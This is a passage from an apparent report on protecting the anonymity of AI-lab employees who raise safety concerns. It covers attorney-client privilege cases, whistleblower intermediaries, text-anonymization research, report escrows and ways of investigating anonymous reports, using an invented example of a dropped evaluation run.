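The best-known exception comes from *Baird v. Koerner* (1960), a ruling by the Ninth Circuit, the federal appeals court that covers California. Some taxpayers had realised they owed more tax, although nobody was investigating them. Their lawyer hired a second lawyer, Alva Baird, who posted a cheque for $12,706.85 to the tax authorities without saying who it was from. Baird did not know the taxpayers' names. The government demanded the names of the people who had hired him, and a trial judge ordered him into custody until he answered.

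The appeals court reversed that order. The government already knew that somebody had underpaid, so the name would have revealed the rest of what the client had confessed to the lawyer in confidence. The judges said the exception might not apply in some situations, including when the client has started a lawsuit or hired the lawyer to help with a future crime or fraud.

A case from the same year, *Matter of Kaplan (Blumenfeld)* (1960), is closer to a safety report. A lawyer for a group of fruit merchants had told city officials that trucks were parking illegally with the support of two powerful politicians. He had learned this from a member of the group, and he refused to name that person when the city's investigations commissioner asked. A judge ordered him to jail, but the New York Court of Appeals overturned the order. It reasoned that the commissioner already had the client's information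 and that only the name still needed protection, "for fear of reprisals, etc."

*Kaplan* may not help every safety reporter. The judges relied on the fact that the client was exposing wrongdoing to public authorities, so a court could treat a report to a company's board or a private expert group differently. Nobody had served the lawyer with a subpoena, which gave the judges a second reason to release him.

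Later courts narrowed *Baird*. In *In Re Grand Jury Subpoena For: William Lathan Osterhoudt* (1983), a man under investigation for drug and tax offences tried to keep a grand jury from learning what he had paid his lawyer, arguing that the payments could incriminate him. The Ninth Circuit rejected this argument because *Baird* protects a name only when revealing it would in substance reveal a confidential communication. As an example, it quoted another court's description of cases "where the substance of a disclosure has already been revealed but not its source".

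This describes an anonymous safety report fairly well, because the company already knows what is in the report but not who wrote it. The narrower test may therefore harm a reporter less than it harmed the drug suspect.

Even so, a reporter could still lose. In April 2020 another appeals court, the Fifth Circuit, upheld an IRS demand for the names of clients who had used a Texas law firm to set up foreign accounts. According to the ABA Journal's *Privilege doesn't protect law firm's client information from IRS summons*, the judges called the exception a "limited and rarely available sanctuary". The court refused to rehear the case that December, though eight of its 17 voting judges wanted to. In a separate opinion issued with the refusal in *Taylor Lohmeyer Law Firm P.L.L.C. v. United States*, a judge argued that the ruling had not changed the law and that privilege still covers a name that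 would reveal why the client sought advice.

The English High Court has protected a client whose position was weaker than that of most safety reporters. Legal Futures' *High Court rules that identity of client is covered by privilege* describes a company that wanted to identify a blogger who had published its confidential information and may have worked there. The blogger had hired solicitors on condition that they keep his name secret, and Sir David Eady refused, "with some reluctance", to make them reveal it. The judge took into account that the blogs seemed dormant and that the blogger had promised not to misuse the information again, so a researcher who was still publishing might lose a similar case.

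A lawyer can at least be expected to resist a subpoena for a client's confidences. A Virginia ethics opinion summarised by the law firm McGuireWoods forbids lawyers to reveal such confidences unless they have challenged the subpoena and a court then orders disclosure. The New York State Bar Association's *Opinion 528* (1981) concluded that a lawyer may delay testifying until an appeal settles whether privilege applies.

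Whatever the lawyer refuses to say, privilege does not stop a party to a lawsuit from questioning the suspected authors themselves.

### The reporter's lawyer and the company's lawyer

None of this protects an employee who confides in the company's own lawyers. Their client is the company, and any privilege over the conversation normally belongs to it. The company can therefore learn what the employee said and choose to give it to a prosecutor or use it in court. An in-house lawyer who promises discretion may later have a professional duty to tell the company.

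Before describing a concern, an employee can ask a lawyer, "Do you represent me?" An outside law firm that the company has hired to run its hotline would usually have to answer no, even though it may sound independent.

### Ombudspersons, journalists and support groups

An ombudsperson is a neutral official who hears concerns privately and helps resolve them. One who knows the company could raise the dropped run with its leaders as a general question about how teams exclude test results, without mentioning that anyone had complained. But an ombudsperson is not the employee's lawyer, so attorney-client privilege would not normally apply. If the company pays the ombudsperson and owns their computer, it may also be able to read any notes, though it would learn less if the ombudsperson wrote down no names.

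Journalists also promise secrecy, and US judges sometimes override those promises. According to the National Whistleblower Center, Judge Cleland ordered *Detroit Free Press* reporter David Ashenfelter to comply with a subpoena about a confidential source, an official who had allegedly leaked information to retaliate against a subordinate. Cleland contrasted this official with a whistleblower who risks a career to expose misconduct, which suggests he would have been more reluctant to make a reporter identify a safety researcher.

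Some non-profits now help AI employees before they decide whether to report anything. AIWI, then called OAISIS, announced its Tor-based question service in *Third Opinion Launches To Help AI Professionals Evaluate Concerning Developments* (2024). The software is based on GlobaLeaks. According to AIWI's *Third Opinion*, AIWI's staff work with the employee to choose independent experts, then contact the experts and run an anonymous exchange.

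The employee is meant to ask without revealing confidential information. Someone on the evaluation team could ask when it is acceptable to exclude a failed run, but could not attach the results. An expert's answer might show that the concern is mistaken, which would spare the employee the risk of reporting it. But the answer could not establish whether the team had done anything wrong.

Psst, another non-profit, does accept non-public information. It opened an encrypted deposit box, the Psst Safe, in January 2025. According to TIME, tech workers can speak to one of its unpaid lawyers immediately, anonymously if they prefer, or leave a deposit unread until somebody else raises a similar concern. Psst tells depositors that their conversations with its legal team are privileged. The Columbia Journalism Review reported that Psst may also approach a journalist who specialises in the subject, so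 a depositor should decide early who may see the material.

A lawyer who has never learned a client's name cannot reveal it, but also cannot easily confirm where the client works. In *Identity Verification and Collective Safety with Psst*, Harvard's ASML, a research lab, describes a method it designed for Psst to let insiders prove their employment while revealing as little else about themselves as possible. Ordinary logins are unsuitable because they give personal information to the company that runs the login service, to the recipient, or to both.

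| Intermediary | Acts for | May hold | Can it withhold a name from a court? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reporter's own lawyer | The reporter | Name, evidence and any signed form | Sometimes, through privilege |
| Company's lawyer | The company | Whatever the employee said | The choice is normally the company's |
| Ombudsperson | Neither side | Notes, or only a memory | Not through attorney-client privilege |
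| Journalist | The news organisation | Messages, and a name if the source gave one | Depends on the place and the judge |
| Third Opinion | The person asking | A question that should contain no secrets | It may have no name to give |
| Psst | The depositor, once its lawyers advise them | An encrypted deposit and some proof of employment | Sometimes, for legal consultations |

Employees should ask any support group, including The Signals Network, another non-profit that helps whistleblowers, whether the person they are speaking to is acting as their lawyer. A caseworker may keep a secret as carefully as a lawyer would, but is less able to refuse a subpoena for it.

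### An expert body that reports a pattern

Saunders wanted the independent expert organisation described in the Right to Warn letter to be able to announce a pattern of concerns without giving details. He thought the organisation should be credible, with a duty to protect confidential information and no incentive from the company to downplay problems.

If the body knew its sources' names, it could confirm that five reports came from five people. With an anonymous mailbox, one employee could have sent all five. The body could also compare the accounts and question each source before it said anything.

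The public would still have to trust the announcement, and the company could fairly object that it cannot answer an accusation without details. The body could partly address both objections by giving the details privately to a regulator, or to directors who had no part in the decision. It would then have to judge which details those readers could trace to an author.

Even the number of people who complained can help expose them. If the body announced that three people who attended the review meeting had complained, and the company knew that only four people attended, each of the four would have a 75% chance of being a source before the company considered any other evidence. Saying "several employees" would be safer, as would naming a broader subject, such as "how the company reports test results". An announcement the week after a heated meeting could still cast suspicion on the people who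 were there.

The body would also need permission to receive the evidence. An SEC rule in eCFR's *Staff communications with individuals reporting possible securities law violations* bars companies from using confidentiality agreements to stop someone from contacting the SEC directly about a possible violation. Neither that rule nor the federal protection for revealing trade secrets to lawyers and officials covers disclosures to a private group of AI experts. The simplest solution would be for developers to sign agreements that let staff share relevant secrets with the body and bar the company from demanding names. This is probably why the letter asked companies to "facilitate" the process.

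### When the intermediary fails

A single intermediary who knows the author's name is also a single point of failure. After hackers broke into the law firm Covington, the SEC demanded the names of clients whose information the hackers might have taken. Covington argued that the names were privileged, but the court disagreed (Troutman, 2023). Someone who reports a concern through a lawyer could therefore lose their anonymity because of an unrelated theft from the lawyer's office.

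Using two lawyers, as in *Baird*, would reduce this risk. The first would know who the author is, and the second would deal with the company without learning the name. But every question would have to pass through two people, and the first lawyer's files would still contain the name.

Most lawyers could not tell whether the evaluation team had a good reason to drop the failed run. A lawyer who rewrote "excluded a failed run" as "falsified the results" would turn an accurate concern into a false accusation, so the author needs to check the final text. One remedy, described in AIWI's *Contact Hub*, is for whistleblower support organisations to bring in AIWI's experts for technical guidance. Experts in a narrow field may know the team, however, so it would be safer to show them only the technical question.

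Rewriting a concern cannot hide that only a few people knew about the dropped run, or that one of them had objected. The choice of lawyer can also help identify the author. If the objector had used the same lawyer in a pay dispute the previous year, the company might recognise the lawyer's name on the letter.

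## Does generalising, delaying or pooling reports protect their authors?

Researchers have some control over which facts a safety report contains, when they submit it and who else joins in. More people could usually have written a vaguer or later report, and a joint report spreads the blame among several people, but all three approaches can make a danger harder to investigate or slower to fix.

### Leaving details out

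In the invented example of the dropped test run, the company considers the person who objected seven times as likely to be the author as anyone else. The table shows what happens if the author removes the meeting from the report, then the run, then the model. The table's figure of 120 people who can see the results for at least one of the company's models is also invented.

| What the author mentions | People who fit | Objector's chance of being the author | What the investigator loses |
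|---|---|---|---|
| The meeting, the run and the model | 4 | 70% | Nothing |
| The run and the model | 6 | 58% | Who was present and what reasons they gave |
| Missing results for this model | 40 | 15% | Which run to look for |
| Missing results for some model | 120 | 6% | Which model to check |

Leaving the meeting out of the report barely hinders the investigation, because someone who knows which run is missing can look up who removed it. If the report doesn't identify the run, the investigator has to compare every test in the log with the published results, which might take days, and if it doesn't name the model, the investigator may never start.

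The figure of 40 also holds only if the reader doesn't already know about the dropped run. The manager who dropped it will probably realise which result is "missing" and remember that only six people knew about it. A regulator would still have 40 possible authors. A vague report therefore protects its author better from strangers than from the manager, who has the most reason to retaliate.

The author could instead ask the investigator to compare the log of test runs with the published results for this model. Any of the 40 might have sent this request after noticing that the totals didn't match, so it doesn't show that the author knew about the decision. It also gives the investigator a precise task, but it works only if the omission left a trace that someone else can find.

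### What rewriting software can do

*Truthful Text Sanitization Guided by Inference Attacks* (Pilán, Manzanares-Salor and colleagues, 2024) describes a tool that makes details vaguer while keeping them true. For each risky phrase, a language model generates five increasingly general replacements. The model then tries to guess the original phrase from each replacement and the surrounding text, and the tool keeps the most specific replacement for which the guesses fail. On European human rights cases, the estimated risk of identification was less than one percentage point higher than when the phrases were deleted.

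For 22% of the phrases, however, the model guessed the original from all five replacements, so the tool used only a label such as "organisation". A manager would be better than the model at guessing what an employee had left out, because the manager knows the team.

Other tools also try to hide the author's writing style. Staufer and colleagues built one for whistleblowers, who mark how worrying each word is before a language model rewrites the text. They tested it on film reviews by 62 people. Software matched 98.81% of the original reviews to their authors, but only 31.22% after the most protective rewriting. Random guessing would have matched 1.6%, so the rewritten reviews probably kept some of each author's style.

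They also reported that the tool preserved up to 73.1% of the meaning, by a standard similarity measure. But that score came from a smaller model on a more cautious setting, so the tool did not achieve both results at once.

The rewriting also introduced errors. When Staufer and colleagues ran the tool on 127 court cases, 20.5% of the rewritten texts contained new dates and 4.7% contained the names of people who were not in the original. In a real whistleblower's testimony, it changed "gray hairs" to "grey body covering". An invented name in a safety report would be more serious, because it could lead an investigator to pursue an innocent person, so the author has to check every line.

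Removing names from a report protects its author much less than rewriting it. Wen and Li tested defences on 143 of their invented interviews, each of which at least one AI model had already matched to the right person. After software masked the names of people, places and organisations, at least one of 12 model configurations still identified the person in 85.3% of the interviews. An attacker with only one model would do worse. Masking reduced average accuracy from 75.1% to 62.0%, and masking and paraphrasing together reduced it to 45.9%.

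A newer method, described in *LLM Anonymization Against Agentic Re-Identification* (Li, Wen and Li, 2026), does better by first using a model with web search to list the details that might identify the speaker. A second model then rewrites the text repeatedly until it can no longer infer those details, and the software fills the altered passages with replacements that keep as much useful information as possible.

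Li and colleagues tried this on 53 real interviews from Anthropic's collection. An AI agent had previously traced each interview to a person or a small group. The ranges cover three attacking models.

| Defence | Interviews still identified, out of 53 |
|---|---|
| Masking names | 26–40 |
| One detailed request to a language model | 23–33 |
| One short request to a language model | 11–18 |
| An earlier repeated-rewriting method | 10–12 |
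| The new method | 0–7 |

The detailed request was less protective than the short one, perhaps because it also listed what the model should preserve. An employee who asks a chatbot to "make this anonymous but keep the important facts" could have the same problem. The new method kept 72% to 76% of the information that Li and colleagues measured, and it works with open models that people can run on their own hardware instead of using the company's AI assistant. It has no mathematical guarantee, and a stronger model might identify more people. A method that adds random noise to the words does have one, but the setting that left nobody identifiable, its strongest, also removed all the useful information.

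These attackers were all strangers searching the web. In *A False Sense of Privacy*, Xin, Mireshghallah and colleagues (2025) tested an attacker who, like a manager, already knew something about the person. They used a commercial tool to remove personal identifiers from patient descriptions in medical exam questions. They then gave a search program three reworded facts about each patient, far fewer than a manager knows about each member of a six-person team, and had it look for the matching record. About 74% of the original information could still be inferred.

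Removing the author's style leaves the facts in place. However neutral its English, the report about the dropped run still points to six people.

### Why not add false details?

An author might try to mislead the company with false details, for example by reporting that a Tuesday meeting took place on Thursday. When Wen and Li had a model replace true details with plausible false ones, the attacking models' average accuracy in identifying the person fell from 75.1% to 34.2%. Some of these models still named the right person after classifying the contradictions as transcription errors.

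Wen and Li also trained a small model to find the passages that had helped earlier attacks. Deleting those passages reduced accuracy to 35.1%, so lying offered almost no advantage over leaving things out.

A false detail in a safety report can do serious damage. An investigator who finds that there was no meeting on Thursday may doubt that anyone dropped a run. If there was a meeting, the people who attended may come under suspicion. The author could also lose legal protection that depends on reporting in good faith, or commit perjury if they signed a form like the one the SEC uses. "Earlier this year" is safer than a false date because it is vague but true.

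### Waiting before reporting

Delaying a report can make it harder to trace to the meeting behind it. After three months, colleagues may have changed teams and talked about the dropped run. If 30 people know about it by then instead of six, the chance that the objector wrote the report falls from 58% to 19%, provided the company realises how far the news has spread.

A delay adds possible authors only if the author waits before sending the report. Someone who first hears about the run in March cannot have written a report that arrived in January.

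The reporting channel can also delay a finished report to hide when it was submitted, since the company could compare that time with calendars and door records. A fixed delay of a week would achieve little, because the company could count back seven days. Random delays or delivering all reports together once a month would work better, but the vendor would also have to keep the exact submission times from the company. A phrase such as "last week's meeting" would still reveal roughly when the report was written.

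Evidence can also be lost while the author waits. If the company overwrites its file records after 90 days, a late report may arrive when nobody can check who opened or changed the results. This makes the author harder to identify, but it also helps the manager by hiding who changed the results.

The more serious drawback of delay is that the danger may continue. If the developer plans to release the model in two weeks and the author waits three months to report, the public could use it for about ten weeks before anyone looks into the missing result. That might be acceptable if the run failed because of a faulty machine, but it would be much harder to justify if the run showed that the model could help someone make a biological weapon.

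### Reporting together

If three of the six people who know about the run report it jointly and say that there are three of them, the company has 20 possible groups of three to consider. It cannot easily single out one person as the source, and the three can support each other's accounts. Text that all three have edited is also harder to match to one person's style.

But each person is now more likely to be one of the reporters. With no other evidence, that chance rises from 1 in 6 to 1 in 2, even for the three colleagues who had no part in the report. If the company still gives the objector seven times the weight of each colleague, the objector's chance rises from 58% to 87.5%, and each colleague's from 8% to 42.5%. A joint report therefore protects the reporters by sharing the blame, but does little to hide them. The three reporters could avoid some of this added suspicion by writing "we"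 without giving a number, or by not revealing that there is more than one author.

The Right to Warn letter shows how pooling can work better. Some signatories stayed anonymous while others gave their names and took public responsibility for it. The letter's demands were also general, so its contents did not identify the anonymous signatories. The same approach would be difficult for a report about a fact that only six people know.

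Colleagues also have to find each other before they can pool their reports. An employee who asks two teammates to join a report reveals the plan to both. If each teammate independently has a 10% chance of telling the manager, there is a 19% chance that the manager hears about it before the report is made.

### Escrow: waiting for a second report

An escrow lets people report together without approaching each other. *Information Escrows* (Ayres and Unkovic, 2012) proposes one for sexual harassment complaints. A victim leaves a complaint with a trusted agent, who forwards it only if someone else accuses the same person. The victim doesn't have to be the first to complain openly, and investigators can be more confident that the second complaint doesn't copy the first, because neither person knew about the other's complaint.

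Ayres and Unkovic suggested that whistleblowers could use the same method. They gave the example of the Los Angeles police, who used to transfer officers far from home as punishment for reporting misconduct, a practice known as "freeway therapy".

Applied to the dropped run, a two-report escrow would work like this:

1. In January, one of the six people deposits a report and asks the agent to release it only if a second person reports the same problem. The company learns nothing.
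2. In March, a colleague deposits a similar report without knowing about the first.
3. The agent compares the two, decides that they match and sends both to the board.

The most important question for the reporters is whether the agent also sends their names. Ayres and Unkovic's escrow keeps reports secret until there are enough of them, then gives up anonymity by filing a complaint on behalf of the people making the allegations. Some later systems deliberately reveal the reporters' identities once there is a match. If the agent withheld the names, the board would know only that two people had reported the problem. Each of the six would then have a 1 in 3 chance of being one of them, but the objector's chance would be 78% if the company still gives that person seven times the weight.

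Callisto, a system for reporting sexual assault at universities, has used a two-report threshold. *Finding Safety in Numbers with Secure Allegation Escrows* (Arun, Kate and colleagues, 2018) reports that 13 universities, with more than 100,000 students in total, had adopted it. Survivors who visited their university's Callisto page were five times as likely to report the crime as those who did not, and the average wait before reporting fell from 11 months to four. However, people who look up a reporting website may already be more willing to report, and the figures don't show how much of the effect came from the two-report threshold.

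### Splitting trust among several organisations

Callisto's deployed system relied on a single organisation to keep reports secret. Its developers also built a cryptographic prototype that turns the accused person's name into a code, so a database can match reports without containing the name. Arun and colleagues found two weaknesses in the prototype. It still reveals to one server who is making a report, which may be enough to guess what the report is about. Someone who broke into the database could also request the code for their own name and count the reports that accuse them.

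Arun and colleagues' design divides each report and its author's identity among several independent organisations. If there were five, two working together would learn nothing, but three could open a report early. Employees would register when they joined the company, before they had anything to report. The organisations would also file dummy reports at random times to hide the timing of real ones.

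Each reporter chooses how many matching reports they want before the system releases theirs. Suppose three people ask for two, three and five. The system releases nothing, because one person wants five reports. It cannot release the other two reports as a pair, because one of those people wants three. If a fourth person then asks for three, the system releases the reports of everyone who asked for two or three, and continues to hold the report of the person who asked for five.

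A higher threshold protects reporters better because each is part of a larger group. Arun and colleagues think having one or two supporters against an employer may be little better than being alone, and suggest that 50 or more might be appropriate. That could suit a complaint about company-wide corruption, but if only six people know about a dropped run, a report about it can never reach a threshold of 50 and will never be read.

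### When the match is wrong or never comes

Even a low threshold may leave most reports unread. The next table shows the chance that a report about the dropped run has enough matches to be read, if each of the other five people decides independently whether to deposit a report about it.

| Reports needed | Each colleague has a 10% chance of reporting | Each colleague has a 20% chance of reporting |
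|---|---|---|
| Two | 41% | 67% |
| Three | 8% | 26% |

The chance of reaching two reports falls to 10% or 20% if only one other person knows about the wrongdoing, and to zero if nobody else does. Ayres and Unkovic therefore think that escrows work best when several people are likely to know and would otherwise stay silent. They would also let anyone with a report in escrow complain directly at any time. Without that right, an escrow could hold back warnings that people would otherwise have sent.

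Matching is also harder for safety concerns than for harassment, where two complaints can at least name the same person. If the agent matches reports by the name of the AI model, a report about the dropped run could trigger the release of one about weak security for the model's weights, although neither author could support the other's claim. Ayres and Unkovic describe a similar problem when one complaint alleges threats and another alleges inappropriate jokes by the same professor. The person with the more serious complaint used the escrow to avoid coming forward alone, but ends up almost alone anyway.

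Stricter matching would miss pairs of reports about the same problem. One employee might write that the team "excluded a failed run" and another that "the biosecurity results look too good". A technical expert could see the connection, but only by reading both reports. An automated system that compares codes would probably need reporters to choose the model and the type of problem from a fixed list.

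Even a correct match doesn't prove that a concern is true. Two people who heard the same false rumour could deposit matching reports, and an investigator might mistake them for independent witnesses.

A suspicious manager could also file a false report about the dropped run. If the threshold is two reports, this would release any genuine report already in escrow. Arun and colleagues try to deter this by revealing everyone's identity to the receiving authority after a match, including that of the person who filed the fake. This could work if the authority is a regulator. If it is the employer, the manager may have little to fear, and the employer would also learn the genuine reporter's name.

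An escrow is a poor choice for reporting an urgent danger. If the developer plans to release the model on Friday, an employee who deposits a report on Monday cannot count on a colleague doing the same by Thursday. The employee could instead leave the account of the meeting in escrow and send the board or a regulator only the short request, which any of 40 people might have written, to compare the test log with the published results. The request might prompt someone to check the results before Friday, even if no second report arrives.

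## Does anonymity make a safety concern harder to investigate?

Whoever receives an anonymous report has to check it, and may have no way to ask the author questions. Checking the report can also expose the author, because colleagues notice when somebody asks about a particular test or requests a particular file. An investigator can avoid much of this risk by planning what to ask, whom to ask and in what order.

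### Checking the dropped test run

Suppose the report about the dropped run reaches an investigator on the invented developer's compliance team. The manager who dropped the run doesn't know about it until the investigator acts.

| Step | What colleagues may notice | What the manager could infer |
|---|---|---|
| Establish which tests the team ran | A request for the log of test runs | Somebody doubts this model's results |
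| Retrieve the missing results | A request to open the team's folder or restore a deleted file | Somebody knows that a run is missing, so the author is probably one of six people |
| Ask the team why it left the run out | The questions, and who receives an invitation | If the questions mention the review meeting, the author is probably one of four |
| Announce the outcome | A corrected result, a new rule or a warning letter | Which facts the author knew, if the letter answers the report point by point |

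The manager could supply the log quickly, but would then know about the inquiry and have time to alter the records. It is safer to get copies from a system administrator, preferably for several models at once. Requests for access to folders also need care, because they often go to the folder's owner, who may be the manager. Copying the records before interviewing anyone protects the evidence and the author.

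The interviews reveal the most about who wrote the report. Asking about the review meeting directs suspicion at the four people who attended, even if the author deliberately left the meeting out of the report and the investigator found it in a calendar. The investigator can instead ask, "Who decides which runs to exclude, and where do you record the reasons?" This can get the same information while revealing less. If the manager then brings up the meeting, the investigator can ask about it freely.

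The investigator should ask all six people the same questions, since colleagues would notice if one person was skipped or another was interviewed for two hours. One of the six may be the report's author, who then has to describe the decision under their own name, hold something back or lie. An author who answers truthfully becomes a named witness without admitting to having written the report. This works only if the interview notes don't reach the manager.

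Some investigators may not see the need for this care. Berendt and Schiffner quote Italy's anti-corruption agency as saying that public bodies generally process anonymous reports while aware that "there is no whistleblower to protect". They reject this view because an anonymous report still has an author whom colleagues may identify.

### Putting questions to the author

With two-way anonymous messaging, the investigator can question the author instead of the team. If the report doesn't say which run is missing, one message could save days of comparing logs, or an interview that alerts the manager. But each answer may shorten the list of possible authors:

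- "Which run is missing?" Only six people could say.
- "What reason did the manager give?" Only the four at the meeting heard it.
- "Do you have a copy of the result?" If two of those four downloaded it, a yes leaves two.

The risk of identifying the author is greatest if their answers reach someone who knows the team, so the investigator could keep the messages out of the main case file and include only facts that other records confirm. It is also better to ask "Where could I check this?" than "How do you know?", because the answer directs the investigator to a record rather than to the author.

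SB 53 requires monthly updates, so a six-month investigation gives the author about six reasons to open the mailbox. On each visit, the author can correct a misunderstanding but might also accidentally reveal identifying details. The company can reduce this risk by posting updates that need no reply and keeping its questions separate.

The company also doesn't know who is reading its updates. A manager who expected a complaint could file a vague report about their own team and use the mailbox to follow the inquiry. An update such as "We have interviewed the four people at the meeting" would therefore reveal too much. Updates still need some substance, because a reporter who gets several empty ones in a row has some reason to go to a regulator. The company could write, "We have compared the test records with the published results and expect to finish in June," which would show a genuine reporter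 that somebody is working on the case.

Many updates would probably go unread. According to NAVEX's *Whistleblowing & Incident Management Benchmark Report 2026* (2026), authors returned at least once to 31% of anonymous reports at the median organisation in 2025, up from 26% a year earlier but below 36% in 2019. NAVEX doesn't show how often organisations had asked authors a question. The median case closed in 28 days, so many ordinary workplace complaints are over by the time a first monthly update would be due. A dispute about a model evaluation could easily take longer.

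### What the hotline figures show

NAVEX's benchmark covers 2.37 million reports to 4,052 organisations. At the median organisation, 55% of reports were anonymous. Safecall (2026), another hotline vendor, reports 56% for its own cases. Both companies have a commercial interest in showing that anonymous reporting works.

Even so, NAVEX found that investigators at the median organisation judged 34% of anonymous reports at least partly correct, compared with 50% of named ones. The true gap may be wider, because NAVEX leaves out cases closed for lack of information, and investigators probably close more cases for that reason when they cannot question the person who made the report.

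However, people report different things anonymously than they do under their own names. Only 8% of reports about data privacy were anonymous, and investigators substantiated 74% of all reports on that subject. For discrimination, which is much harder to prove, 40% were anonymous and 32% were substantiated. NAVEX's clients received roughly equal numbers of reports on the two subjects. Suppose there were 1,000 of each, and anonymity made no difference to the outcome within either subject. Investigators would still substantiate only 39% of the anonymous reports and 57% of the named ones, because most of the anonymous reports would be about discrimination. Subject matter alone could therefore produce a gap as large as NAVEX's. The published figures don't show how much of the gap it explains.

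Substantiation rates also vary with how a concern is reported. NAVEX's data include concerns that staff raised in person or that managers entered themselves. Only 3% of these were anonymous at the median organisation, and investigators substantiated 60%. Web reports were more often anonymous than telephone reports (71% against 50%), yet investigators substantiated more of them (39% against 33%), which suggests that anonymity alone does not determine whether a report can be substantiated.

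None of this is about AI safety. The closest of NAVEX's 24 categories is perhaps product quality and safety, where 18% of reports were anonymous and investigators substantiated 69%.

Academic research on the same vendor's data is more informative about hotlines in general than about anonymity. In *Evidence on the Use and Efficacy of Internal Whistleblowing Systems*, Stubben and Welch (2020) analysed nearly two million reports to more than 1,000 listed US companies. More than half of the reports concerned human resources. Companies that received more reports later had fewer and smaller government fines and lawsuits, perhaps because reports help companies fix problems early, or because well-run companies both welcome reports and break fewer laws. Stubben and Welch could not study how investigators handle a technical claim because they had no access to what reporters wrote in their own words.

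In NAVEX's data, managers were 47.7% more likely to substantiate second-hand reports than first-hand ones, according to Security Magazine, perhaps because people repeat a colleague's story only when they find it convincing. If the same is true of safety concerns, an investigator shouldn't dismiss an author who only heard about the dropped run, and needn't press them to say whether they witnessed it.

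### Do investigators take anonymous reports less seriously?

Hunton and Rose (2011) tested this question in *Effects of Anonymous Whistle-Blowing and Perceived Reputation Threats on Investigations*, which the journal has since retracted. They asked 83 audit committee members, the directors who oversee a company's accounts, to assess an allegation of accounting fraud, and reported that these directors found an anonymous allegation less credible and gave it fewer resources. According to the retraction notice, reproduced in full in Retraction Watch's *Former accounting prof adds his 32nd retraction* (2015), Hunton's university found compelling evidence that he had fabricated data in two other studies, and he gave no evidence to support the data in this one. The result is therefore unreliable, although it could still be true.

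*The Effects of Reputation Threat and Whistle-Blowing Report Source* (Guthrie, 2008), a doctoral project, adapted the same case. In the experiment, 47 heads of internal audit and 47 deputies read about an alleged fraud reported by either a named or an anonymous employee. They rated the report's credibility and decided how much to spend on investigating it. They found the anonymous report less credible, but the resources they assigned did not differ significantly. Guthrie concluded from their comments that they had deliberately set their doubts aside.

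This is mildly reassuring, but a study of 94 people could miss a real difference, and people may be more conscientious with an imaginary budget than with a real backlog. The published version, *Chief Audit Executives’ Evaluations of Whistle-Blowing Allegations* (Guthrie, Norman and Rose, 2012), also reports lower credibility for anonymous reports. Rose had worked with Hunton and later asked journals to retract papers that used Hunton's data.

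### Is it fair to the accused?

A manager who never learns who made an accusation cannot question the accuser's motives or hold them responsible for a lie. Berendt and Schiffner accept that this is unfair to the accused person. They quote F. A. Elliston's reply from a 1982 paper on the ethics of anonymous whistleblowing. Elliston agreed that people have a right to protect themselves against false accusations that could ruin their careers. But he argued that they don't need the accuser's name for this, as long as someone investigates properly, establishes whether the accusation is true and makes the result widely known. He called the demand that an accuser come forward "a bully's challenge" when it comes from the powerful.

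The argument works well for the dropped run, because an investigator can check the log for it no matter who wrote the report. It is weaker on the manager's motives. If the only evidence that the manager said "leave it out, it looks bad" is one anonymous person's memory, the manager could reasonably want to know who claims to have heard it and whether they bear a grudge. An investigator should either find a second source for the remark or omit it from the findings.

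Elliston's conditions are also hard to meet when an inquiry neither confirms the accusation nor clears the manager. Colleagues who heard about the accusation may go on believing it. Even a clear result may be hard to publicise if it concerns a model's ability to help with a biological weapon. If the manager is cleared, the company could at least tell everyone who had learned of the accusation.

Malicious reports seem to be uncommon. Berendt and Schiffner cite research that found that only a small share of reports were abusive, and Transparency International, which campaigns for anonymous channels, considers false or trivial reports rare and easy to filter. But companies often decide for themselves which reports count as abusive. Stubben and Welch mention the worry that employees who expect to lose their jobs will file frivolous complaints to gain legal protection as whistleblowers. Such employees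 would want the company to know who had complained, so this is a stronger argument against named reports than against anonymous ones.

Reporting under a real name doesn't guarantee a proper investigation. Transparency International describes how Pav Gill, a senior lawyer at the German financial company Wirecard, reported suspected accounting fraud internally under his own name. Wirecard relieved him of his duties and then forced him out. He took his findings to a journalist, and the scandal eventually led to the company's insolvency.

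Defenders of anonymity also argue that some people would never report their concerns without it. In the 2021 survey of EU residents that Transparency International cites, 45% feared reprisals for reporting corruption. But an anonymous channel may not always bring in more reports. Guthrie cites 2007 research by Kaplan and Schultz suggesting that introducing one may make people less willing to report through any channel.

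NAVEX's medians give a rough estimate of how many extra reports would offset the lower substantiation rate of anonymous ones. In the worst case, anonymity causes the whole gap in substantiation and everybody who used to give a name stops doing so. A company that received 100 named reports and substantiated 50 would then need 147 anonymous reports to substantiate the same number, and its investigators would have 97 unsubstantiated reports to deal with instead of 50. The extra work might not be worth it for minor complaints, but when the concern is about a dangerous model, missing one true report is probably far worse than checking 47 more that come to nothing.

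### Ways to investigate without exposing the author

The investigator should not answer to anyone the report concerns. All four developers that answered a question about this in the Future of Life Institute's 2025 survey (OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind and xAI) said that whoever handles reports can investigate senior managers and hire outside experts without approval. These are the companies' own descriptions. An investigator from outside the team may have to ask more questions because they know less about its work.

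It also matters whether the investigator approved the process that allegedly failed. The auditors in Guthrie's experiment found a report less credible when it alleged that someone had exploited weaknesses in controls that had already been evaluated. By the same reasoning, whoever approved the developer's testing rules is a poor choice to judge whether a team got around them.

An outside technical expert can supply the missing knowledge by examining the evidence, without seeing the report. The investigator could send the expert the run log, the test plan and the machine's service record, and ask whether there was a good reason to exclude the run. The expert might find that the machine was faulty, which would clear the manager. The company may refuse to let the most dangerous results leave the building, in which case the expert would have to examine them there.

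A routine review of many projects can hide the reason for looking at one of them. Richter and Kusner proposed random audits for outside auditors, and a company could apply the same idea internally. Suppose there is a 2% chance in any three-month period that somebody reports a given team, and that a report always leads to a review. If the company otherwise reviews the team in only one period out of a hundred, there is a 67% chance that a reviewed team was reported. If the company also picks one team in four at random every period, that chance is about 8%. A manager who remembers an objection at a meeting might put the initial chance of a report at 20% instead of 2%. The chance that a review followed a report would then be 96% with the rare reviews and 50% with the random ones.

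The reviews have to be real, and the company has to start them before it needs them. A first "routine" review in the week after a heated meeting would not seem routine, and staff who found out that a review was only a cover story would distrust the next one. Checking ten models also takes longer than checking one, so if a release is two weeks away, the investigator may have to start with the model named in the report and accept the greater risk to the person who reported it.

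Finally, the author can give their name to one person, ideally an outside investigator. That person can then test the author's account properly, make sure the interviews don't single the author out, and notice if the company later moves the author off a project. The author then depends on that person's discretion and ability to resist a court order. It is usually better to start anonymously and decide later, after judging from the investigator's questions how careful the investigator is, because the author can't take back a name once it's given.

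## How can an auditor test a developer's anonymity claims?

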